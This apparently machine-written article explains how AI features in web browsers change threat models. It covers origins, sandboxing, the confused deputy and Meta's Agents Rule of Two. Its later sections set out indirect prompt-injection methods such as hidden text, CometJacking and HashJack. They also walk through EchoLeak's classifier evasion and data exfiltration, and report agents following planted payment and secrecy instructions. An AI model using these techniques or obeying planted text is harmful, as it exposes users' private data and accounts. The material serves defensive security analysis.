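# Language models as attack surfaces: how the threat model of a software product changes, with the web browser as the main case

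## Threat models and browser security before AI features

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Software companies now build these models into web browsers, mail programs and office suites, where they read pages and messages written by strangers. An ordinary program only displays or stores that text, but when a product acts on a model's output, the text can change what the product does. The company then has to reconsider what it can promise to protect, and against whom. The web browser is probably the hardest case, because people are often logged in to their bank, mail and work accounts in the same browser they use to open any other page. The mechanisms that keep those accounts and pages separate are decades old and were not designed with language models in mind.

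### The basic terms, with a mail program as the example

A threat model describes what a product protects, from whom, and by what means, and which attacks are out of scope. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, organises threat modelling around four questions associated with the security writer Adam Shostack: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

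A mail program on a laptop, for example, might hold ten years of messages and the password to the mail server. The adversary could be anyone who knows the owner's address, since that is enough to send a message. An attached picture might exploit a bug in the code that decodes pictures, or a message might load an image from the sender's server, revealing when the owner opened it. W3C sorts the possible responses into eliminating a threat, reducing it, transferring it to someone else and accepting it. The developers could eliminate the threat from scripts in messages by never running them, and reduce the threat from remote images by loading them only when the reader asks. They could transfer another threat by leaving disk encryption to the operating system. They would probably accept that a thief who uses the unlocked laptop can read everything.

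Developers can reasonably accept a threat if they document the decision. Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, does this in its *Chrome Security FAQ*. Chrome's threat model excludes attackers who can log in to the device as its user, because they can alter the program files and no application can defend itself against that. The Chrome team also specifies which failures of Safe Browsing, the feature that warns people about known malicious sites, count as security bugs. A malicious site's absence from the blocklist generally doesn't count, but a listed site's ability to bypass the warning without any action by the user does.

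A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input to it or draw data from it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes both in its entry for *attack surface*, though people tend to forget the data going out. A mail program's attack surface includes messages, attachments, the server connection and the update channel. It also includes remote images, because loading one sends information about the reader off the machine.

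A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The mail program has one between itself and the internet, and another between the code that decodes attachments and the code that holds the password. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* explains that developers may need to treat whatever crosses a trust boundary as untrusted, and either check it or block it.

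A security boundary is a trust boundary that the vendor commits to enforcing, so crossing it counts as a vulnerability. Under its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft by default issues a security update only if a reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft publishes a list of its security boundaries, and a component that is not on the list does not count as one. It classes User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as a "defense-in-depth" feature. These features make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection, and someone who finds a way around the prompt should not expect a security update for that alone.

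*Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. It proposes instead that a company that draws a trust boundary should commit to it, then publicly abandon it if it proves no good. That reform seems reasonable, but the narrower meaning is more useful for describing how vendors behave today, because it tells a reader what the vendor has promised. The promise can differ between platforms for the same function. When an employee gets around a company policy in Chrome on an ordinary computer, the Chromium team generally doesn't consider it a security bug. On a ChromeOS device it may be one, because Chrome is tied more deeply into the operating system there and can give stronger guarantees.

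### Origins and the same-origin policy

Most of a browser's job is running code from strangers, which a mail program can refuse to do. Websites began as documents and turned into programs, so Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes the modern browser as an "operating system for programs". A person who opens a newspaper, a bank and a game in three tabs is running software from at least three organisations that have no reason to trust one another.

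The browser tells them apart by origin. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as a triple:

origin = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is the protocol at the front of the address, usually http or its encrypted form https. The host is the full name of the server. The port is a number that picks out one service on that server, and when the address omits it the browser fills in the default, 80 for http and 443 for https. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. The rest of the address, the path to a particular page, plays no role. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, illustrate this by comparing four addresses with the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

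| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | No | Different port |

Browsers treat the http and https versions of one site as separate origins because, as Barth explains, someone who controls the network, say in a café, can tamper with an unencrypted page on its way to the reader. If the browser ignored the scheme, the altered page could then access the encrypted one and undo the protection that encryption gave. The full host name matters because different people often control different parts of one domain. A university may let students publish pages on its main server while it manages grades on another,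 and a student's page should have no access to the grades. Origins do not separate the students from one another, though, since all their pages on the main server share one origin. Barth calls the granularity of origins partly a historical artefact.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts of one origin from reading the data of another. As Wang and colleagues describe it, when the browser loads a page, it labels the environment in which the page's scripts run with the page's origin. It labels other pages' data with those pages' origins. When a script requests data, the browser compares the two labels and grants access only if they match exactly. The result doesn't depend on what the script is for or how plausible its request looks.

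The rule also applies inside a single tab. A page can embed another page in a frame called an iframe, which is how sites usually show maps, videos and advertisements from other sites. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a hostile site that loads a bank's page in an iframe. The user sees both pages on one screen, but neither page can read or interact with the other unless the pages explicitly allow it.

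The same-origin policy generally stops a page from reading data from other origins, but Barth notes that a page may display images and frames from them, run their scripts and send them information. A browser that blocked all requests to other origins could not follow a link from one site to another. But allowing these requests lets a hostile page make the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, an attack known as cross-site request forgery. Imported scripts are also a risk because they run with all the privileges of the page that imports them. A bank that loads another company's visitor counter is therefore trusting that company with everything on the page.

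Much the same happens by accident when a website carelessly inserts a visitor's comment into a page and the browser treats part of the comment as a script, which then runs with the site's own authority. This is called cross-site scripting, and it is an old example of data turning into instructions. Web developers can reliably prevent it because the grammar of web pages defines where text ends and script begins, so a site can encode a comment to make the browser display it rather than run it.

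A person who copies an account number from a bank's tab and pastes it into a tax form moves data from one origin to another without violating the same-origin policy. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy targets automated flows, which software carries out without the user's involvement. Here the user knows about the transfer and has authorised it. The policy therefore leaves users to judge whether such a transfer is sensible, and their judgement is harder to rely on once a browser agent can move data between sites on its own.

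### The sandbox and site isolation

The code that enforces the same-origin policy, like any code, has bugs. Chromium therefore adds further protection by splitting the browser into operating system processes, each with its own memory. A privileged browser process manages windows, files and network access. Separate renderer processes do the risky work of interpreting pages and running their scripts.

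Each renderer runs in a sandbox, without most of the rights a normal program has. On Windows, Chromium gives the renderer an access token so restricted that it can open almost nothing itself, and the browser process has to obtain nearly every resource on its behalf. An attacker who takes over a renderer must therefore still get past the sandbox to reach the user's files.

But a sandbox around the renderer does little to protect one website from another if both run inside it, and for years they often did. Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) wrote in *Site Isolation* that the production browsers of the time ran several processes but placed different websites in the same one. Site isolation changed this in Chrome by putting pages from different sites, including those embedded as iframes, in separate processes. The browser process locks a renderer to one site before loading any content and checks the renderer's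 requests against that lock. It also keeps most sensitive data from other sites, such as web pages and PDF files, out of the renderer unless the server that owns the data allows the transfer.

This follows from the Chrome team's threat model, which assumes that determined attackers will manage to take over a renderer. Chromium's *Site Isolation* counts the potentially exploitable bugs in renderer components over five releases, from version 69 to version 73: 10, 5, 13, 13 and 15. Years of training, automated testing and payments to outside researchers had not brought the number down. Spectre attacks added another risk by exploiting the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. These attacks can read a process's memory even when the browser has no bugs, so another site's data is safe only in a different process.

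The Chromium project lists several limits to site isolation. A "site" is coarser than an origin because it consists only of the scheme and the registered domain. For example, `https://foo.example.com:8080` belongs to the site `https://example.com`, and several origins of one site may share a process. On Android, Chrome isolates only some sites, mainly those where people log in, and devices with less than 2 GB of memory get no site isolation. Chrome on iOS, which runs on Apple's WebKit engine, doesn't have it either. When Chrome began isolating every site on desktop computers, the team accepted an increase in memory use of about 10 to 13 per cent.

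Microsoft lists a "web browser boundary" among the security boundaries it commits to servicing. This boundary requires that an unauthorised website must not be able to violate the same-origin policy or tamper with the code and data protected by the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser.

### Chromium's rule of 2

Chromium's developers also follow *The Rule Of 2*, a rule of thumb that code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language, and high privilege. The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*.

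Chrome's security team will generally not approve code that handles untrustworthy input, is written in an unsafe language and runs with high privilege, because an ordinary bug in such code can be disastrous. Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format, which covers nearly everything on the web. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and an attacker who crafts the input can sometimes use that mistake to take control. High privilege includes running with the rights of the user's own account, as Chrome's browser process does. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 public bugs in Chromium's highest severity class were obviously due to memory corruption.

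Suppose a developer wants Chrome to display a PNG image from an unknown website, using a decoder written in C. The input is untrustworthy and the language is unsafe, so the decoder must not run with high privilege. It runs in a sandboxed process and passes back a plain grid of pixels, a format simple enough for privileged code to accept. Alternatively, the developer could rewrite the decoder in Rust, a memory-safe language. The Chromium project acknowledges that some existing code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, reads a lot of untrustworthy data, and is not sandboxed by default.

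The rule covers memory safety when a program reads input. It does not make the content of the input trustworthy. As the rule's documentation notes, a file path can arrive intact in a well-tested format and still be a malicious attempt to reach a forbidden folder. With language models, most of the problems come from the content, and Chromium has since added separate guidelines for these models.

### How a language model receives its context

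Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model receives these numbers as one sequence, *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ, and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Models that accept images convert them into further entries in the sequence.

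A model's context is everything it receives for one response. When someone asks a browser's assistant to summarise a recipe, the context might begin with a few hundred words of instructions from the browser's developers, followed by the user's short request and then two thousand words of recipe and reader comments. Developers usually put special markers between these parts and train the model to give the parts different weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned. The browser compares labels before it lets a script read a page, but no code inside the model makes such a comparison before one passage affects how the model handles another.

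The context also grows as a conversation continues, because the model retains nothing between responses and the product supplies the earlier conversation again each time. Wang and colleagues describe a browser agent with an interaction history that records the user's instructions and the agent's observations and answers at every step. Data from one page may therefore still be in the context after the agent has moved to another.

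### Four kinds of AI feature in a browser

An AI feature is a product function that passes data to a language model and uses the model's output. Browsers have several, and they differ a good deal in what data the model can access and what actions it can take.

A page summariser is the most confined AI browser feature. The browser puts the current page's text into a fixed request and displays the model's answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI-equipped browsers in early 2026 and found that the most restrictive gave the model only limited information about a page, in a predefined format.

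A side-panel assistant lets the user hold a conversation next to the page and bring in other pages. Its context lasts longer and mixes more sources, but it still produces only text for a person to read.

A browser agent reads pages and also clicks, types and navigates for the user. Someone can ask it to find a flight and fill in the booking form, and it will plan the steps and carry them out in the browser where that person is logged in. ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers built around such an agent, while Claude for Chrome adds one as an extension. Most of the least restrictive systems that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested appeared to operate the browser as a human user would. In many products the agent is in the same side panel as the assistant, so the user may not notice when it switches from answering questions to taking actions.

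A browser can keep a small language model on the user's device and let scripts on web pages call it, for example to translate a review or shorten a draft. The website, rather than the user, then writes the request and receives the answer, and the user may see neither.

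## What a language model adds to a product's threat model

A browser without a language model only has to display a hotel review and make sure that no part of it runs as a script. If the browser has an assistant that summarises reviews, the meaning of the text matters too, because a reviewer can include instructions to change what the assistant does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, where the instructions come from content the model reads rather than from the user.

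### The threat model before and after

The threat model of a browser changes roughly as follows once it has an assistant that can read pages and act on them.

| | Browser without a model | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | People who run a page, supply a script to it or control the network | Anyone whose text the model may read, such as a reviewer or the sender of an email |
| Entry points | The code that interprets pages, scripts, images and network traffic | The wording of pages, messages and documents, including text that a human reader can't see |
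| Assets | Each site's data, saved passwords, the user's files | The model's context, which may combine data from several sites, and the accuracy of its answers |
| Authority | A script has the authority of its own origin | An agent can have the user's authority on every site where the user is logged in |
| Ways out for data | Requests made by a page's scripts, with data they can already read | Addresses the agent opens, images its answers load, searches it runs, messages it sends |

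The biggest change is probably in who can attack. On a well-built site, someone posting a review used to pose little threat to other readers, because the site's encoding prevents cross-site scripting. That encoding doesn't stop planted instructions, since the assistant receives the same text that everyone else sees. Attackers also need less technical knowledge. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, points out that attackers don't have to know the names or formats of an agent's tools. They can describe the result they want in ordinary language, and the model works out the request.

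Engineers who review a product's entry points usually look for malformed input, but an attack through a language model may not contain any. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent that uses two tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Both servers work correctly and exchange only valid messages, yet hidden text on a web page can lead the agent to read a local file and send it over the network. Checking either server alone would miss this, because the two are connected through the model's context.

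The model's context is also a new asset, and it often leaves the user's computer. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, treats the model provider's servers as a separate trust zone, because everything that enters a remotely hosted model's context is sent to them.

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how a manipulated model with tools can take incorrect actions instead of only producing incorrect text. The usual access checks don't catch these actions, because the agent is logged in properly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions anyone has authorised, so they also have to verify whom an agent is acting for.

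### The confused deputy

Programs were in this position long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could specify a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer specified the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

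The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He concluded that the system needed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he could not have given it one for the billing records because he never had one.

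A program becomes a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. This happens to a browser agent if someone plants instructions in a hotel review that get it to open the user's mail. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent's situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Researchers use the term in a narrower sense as well. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the condition is:

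(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee might ask a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the personnel database and the employee doesn't, so the agent should refuse. This is close to Hardy's story, where the person who gave the command also lacked permission. But people are generally entitled to read their own mail, so the condition is false for the user of a browser agent. A system that compared the agent's actions with the user's permissions would find nothing wrong, because the reviewer is the one without permission and the check doesn't consider the reviewer. The broader sense is therefore more useful for browsers.

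Capabilities also help less here than they would have at Tymshare. *Silent Egress* explains that in the classical case it is unclear which principal the program is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended. The user may well have given the agent access to the mailbox, perhaps for a different task an hour earlier. The agent can't reliably tell whether a request to use that access came from the user or from a web page. Capabilities limit the damage only if the user or the browser grants them narrowly, task by task.

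### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that many web developers are mistaken in assuming they already know this problem and its solution. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the post, which the agency published in December 2025.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, the visitor can type SQL to add a command of their own. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder and supply the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as an instruction. This works because databases already handle commands and data differently, and the parameterised query only has to enforce that difference.

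A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data to enforce. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but in the model's context it is part of the same sequence as the developer's instructions. David C accepts that training the model to prioritise the real instructions, or marking the CV as data, makes attacks harder. But he sees such techniques as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

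This is a prediction, and someone may yet build a model that processes instructions and data separately. But the argument seems sound for products built on current models, because their developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", doesn't really disagree. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls naming it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C worries that the name makes people expect the same fix.

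He assumes that some attacks will succeed, so he advises developers to expect planted text to achieve whatever an attacker could with direct access to the model's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system. David C also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads mail from strangers would then have only a stranger's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would leave a browser agent on the open web with almost no authority, so products that let an agent read arbitrary pages and act in the user's accounts are far from following it.

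David C also fears that attacks on language models could follow the same course as SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against it. Better defaults made it rare only after about a decade of breaches.

The NCSC's more recent advice also concentrates on limiting damage. In August 2026 it urged organisations with AI agents to adopt sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is interim while formal guidance is being prepared.

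### The lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two

If developers can't rule out prompt injection, they need a way to tell which products it would hurt most. A popular test is Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three features into exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

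Later writers have sometimes strengthened the claim. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with all three features as "unconditionally exploitable". Willison wrote only that there is a "very good chance" that a model will follow a planted instruction, since models don't do the same thing every time. His claim also covers only data theft.

The trifecta is a useful concept partly because ordinary code can stop an agent from having all three parts. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a fictional company where an agent that may read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If other parts of the system grant both kinds of permission, a filter removes the permission to communicate. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually also by blocking the route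 by which data could leave. People who connect tools to a model themselves have no vendor to do this for them. A single tool can even supply the whole trifecta, as Willison found with a GitHub connector that could read reports filed by strangers, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test beyond data theft. Under this rule an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

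- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Meta illustrates the rule with a mail assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developers could remove A (untrusted input) by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B (access to sensitive systems or private data) by running it in a test environment without the real inbox. They could restrict C (changing state or communicating externally) by having a person check each draft before it goes to anyone outside a trusted list.

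Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties under supervision, such as human approval, although the diagram is titled "Choose Two". The rule applies "within a session", which matters because planted text stays in the context. An agent that reads a hostile page in the morning and opens the mailbox in the afternoon is still at risk unless its context is cleared in between. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

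Meta's rule takes its name from Chromium's rule of 2, which is mainly about memory safety. Meta's rule applies even if the code has no memory bugs, because rewriting the browser in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not make the model less likely to follow an instruction in a hotel review.

### Whether removing one element is enough

Completely removing any one element of the trifecta prevents data theft, but the agent's ability to send data out is hard to remove completely. Trail of Bits got data past a list of approved sites by having the agent look up non-existent addresses under an approved domain, so that the lookup carried the data.

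Other harms don't require sending data out. Suppose a mail assistant can read incoming messages and delete them, but can't send anything, open links or load images. A stranger's message might get it to delete a letter from the owner's landlord. The trifecta is incomplete and no data has left the mailbox, but the owner may miss a deadline. In Hardy's story, the company likewise lost its billing records without anyone stealing them.

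Meta's rule does cover the mail assistant, because deleting a message changes state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this extension but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter for the user's security, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

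The rule still holds after this reply, but it is hard to apply because a developer has to decide in advance which systems are "sensitive". The developer may not think of a shared calendar as sensitive until a planted instruction moves a hospital appointment.

Prompt injection can also cause harm through false answers. If a summary of a hotel's page gives a fraudster's phone number and the guest calls it, the guest may lose money even though the software only displayed text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) therefore seems slightly too narrow when it claims that any prompt injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent wasn't supposed to have. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from its rule because it considers the consequences less serious. It also concedes that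 designs which satisfy the rule can fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### One assistant at four levels of access

How much an attacker gains from the same planted text depends on what the assistant can reach. Suppose someone is choosing a hotel, with guest reviews open in one tab, a payslip in another and webmail in a third. One review contains instructions for the assistant, which follows them. Each level below includes the abilities of the levels above it.

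| The assistant can | What the attacker gains | Trifecta complete? | Meta's properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise the page of reviews | Control of the summary, such as false praise or a false phone number | No | A |
| 2. See all open tabs | False answers about the other tabs too, which real details from the payslip make more convincing | No | A, B |
| 3. Open links | Data from the payslip and the mail, sent as part of an address on the attacker's server | Yes | A, B, C |
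| 4. Act in logged-in accounts | Use of the accounts themselves: sending mail, ordering goods, changing settings, reading data that no tab had open | Yes | A, B, C |

The first two levels are this safe only if the assistant displays plain text. If its answers can load images or include clickable links, the image or link address can carry private data out, and the feature belongs at level 3. The description of level 1 also applies only to public pages. When the page is an inbox, the summariser reads a stranger's message together with private mail, so it already has property B.

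A model's ability to open links is what lets private data out. Opening a link can also have side effects. Trail of Bits built a page that got an agent to open a login link, which silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account to be their own.

Both tests treat levels 3 and 4 the same, although an attacker who can send mail in someone's name can do far more than one who has read a payslip. The trifecta and Meta's rule identify when the danger becomes serious, but they don't measure how much it grows after that. David C's worst-case assumption is better for this purpose because it requires the developer to consider what an attacker would do with each tool.

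Vendors have added restrictions that move an agent back towards the lower levels. The Hacker News reports that Google limits which origins Chrome's agent can read and act on for a given task. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't require the user's accounts. He considered the logged-in mode most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison thought the logged-out mode was very smart, but he objected that users have to make a security decision when they choose between the modes, which he called an unfair burden on almost anyone.

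## How planted content takes control of an AI feature

Someone who plants instructions in a hotel review has no direct access to the browser of the person who later opens the page. The attack works only if four things happen in order: the attacker plants the text, the product brings it into the model's context, the model follows it, and the result leaves through an action or an answer.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that a product which retrieves web pages or mail lets strangers give hostile instructions to its language model, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something users did by typing such instructions into a chatbot.

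### Planting the text and getting it read

Attackers can plant text on their own websites, in comments, forum posts or reviews on other people's sites, or in an email to the victim. Some leave the text in plain view. Others hide it by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to nothing or positioning it outside the visible page, but a program that extracts text for a model may still pick it up.

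In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a collection of injection attempts found on live web pages. One page, an advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 attempts, which its author had labelled by technique in the source code. Visible text was the most common delivery method overall, at 37.8 per cent. For example, a site that impersonated a betting company had its instructions in the footer, where few people look.

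Images can also carry planted instructions if the model can read them. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet and other AI browsers were vulnerable to screenshots containing instructions that a person couldn't see.

A web address can also carry the instructions, so the attacker may not need a page. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* describes CometJacking, an attack that put instructions in the part of a link that normally holds things like search terms. They directed Comet to consult its memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. HashJack puts instructions after the # sign in the address of a legitimate site. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the server, so the site's owner can't filter it.

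Planting fails if a moderator deletes the comment or a mail filter blocks the message. But the attacker can easily try again elsewhere, or put the content on their own website, which nobody moderates.

The text then has to reach a model. A page summariser reads it only if the user opens the page and asks for a summary. A browser agent may come across it while doing something else, so some attackers try to get their pages ranked high in search results. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a website that posed as the documentation of a Python library. The attacker had filled the site with keywords about installation problems, so an agent trying to fix a programmer's error could easily find it. Scammers who want to fool an automated ad reviewer have an easier task, because the reviewer reads whatever they submit.

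Planted text may also never reach the model. The product might pass on only the text visible on the screen, or a filter might detect the instructions and remove them.

### Getting the model to follow it

A model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so whether it follows planted text depends on its training, the text's wording and whatever else is in the context. Unit 42 classed 85.2 per cent of the methods it saw attackers use to get past a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as pretending to be an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance task. More technical tricks, such as splitting a command into pieces, were rare.

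Zscaler's researchers tested this attack on an agent they built that could browse the web and make payments, with no spending limit. The fake library page contained hidden text claiming that a $3 licence would fix an error, along with a payment link. The researchers ran the agent in a sandbox with each of 26 models. It paid when using four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

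Another test used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text giving the site's address as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also in the context. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the context included other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

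Both attacks failed with most models. But an attacker can leave planted text on a public page until a susceptible agent visits.

### Getting the result out

What an attacker can gain depends on what the assistant can access. Trail of Bits notes that even an assistant without tools for fetching private data can leak the conversation so far if it can send data out.

Data can leave through a link, an image, a web request, an email or a public comment. This stage fails if the product blocks the route, the user refuses to approve the action, or the model lacks the necessary tool. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk". That is broadly right for data theft, but researchers showed with Comet that the model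 behind a "summarise" button may be able to do more than summarise.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The EchoLeak vulnerability illustrates all four stages outside browser agents. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send an employee an email that Copilot may read. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got private data out with a single email.

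Aim Labs worded the planted email as though its instructions were for the employee, and never mentioned AI or Copilot. The email got past Microsoft's classifier, which was supposed to catch prompt injection before it reached Copilot's model. Ravia thinks these classifiers are hard to train because planted instructions can take almost any topic, tone or language, and good collections of real examples are scarce.

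**Reaching the context.** Copilot then had to retrieve this email from everything it could search. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds material related to the user's question and adds it to the model's context. Many RAG systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email on one topic would match only a few questions.

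Aim Labs therefore sent a long email with many sections. Each had a heading on an office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. A system that splits long documents into pieces would then have a matching piece for many questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

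**Following the instructions.** In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive information in the context to be put in a web address on the attacker's server. To keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, the attacker also asked the "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot was the confused deputy of Hardy's story. Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", where text from outside an organisation gets the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent.

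To get the data out, the attack had to pass two conventional Microsoft defences. One removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common link format that keeps the address separate from the text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so Aim Labs switched to an image, which a browser fetches automatically.

The second defence was a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load a page's content. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed several of Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs found that one of these, part of Teams, would fetch any address on request. The employee's browser requested the image through Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

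The model followed a stranger's instructions, but the theft also depended on gaps in the link filter and the list of permitted servers. Microsoft could close those gaps without changing the model. This matters when vendors choose defences, because a gap in a filter is usually much easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow text.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The details became public on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In the catalogue entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft describes the flaw as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

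Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while NIST scored it 7.5 ("high"). Both agreed that the attack was easy, needed no privileges and could seriously compromise confidentiality. Microsoft gave the higher score because it judged that the effects reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data.

Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a real company. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the vulnerability and customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) cites later analyses that agree. This evidence probably rests largely on the company's own records, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and outsiders can't easily check.

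Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These views are compatible. Stealing data through an address in a model's answer was an old idea, but Ravia says that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or tightly restricted what the attacker could steal.

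### A Reddit comment and Perplexity's Comet

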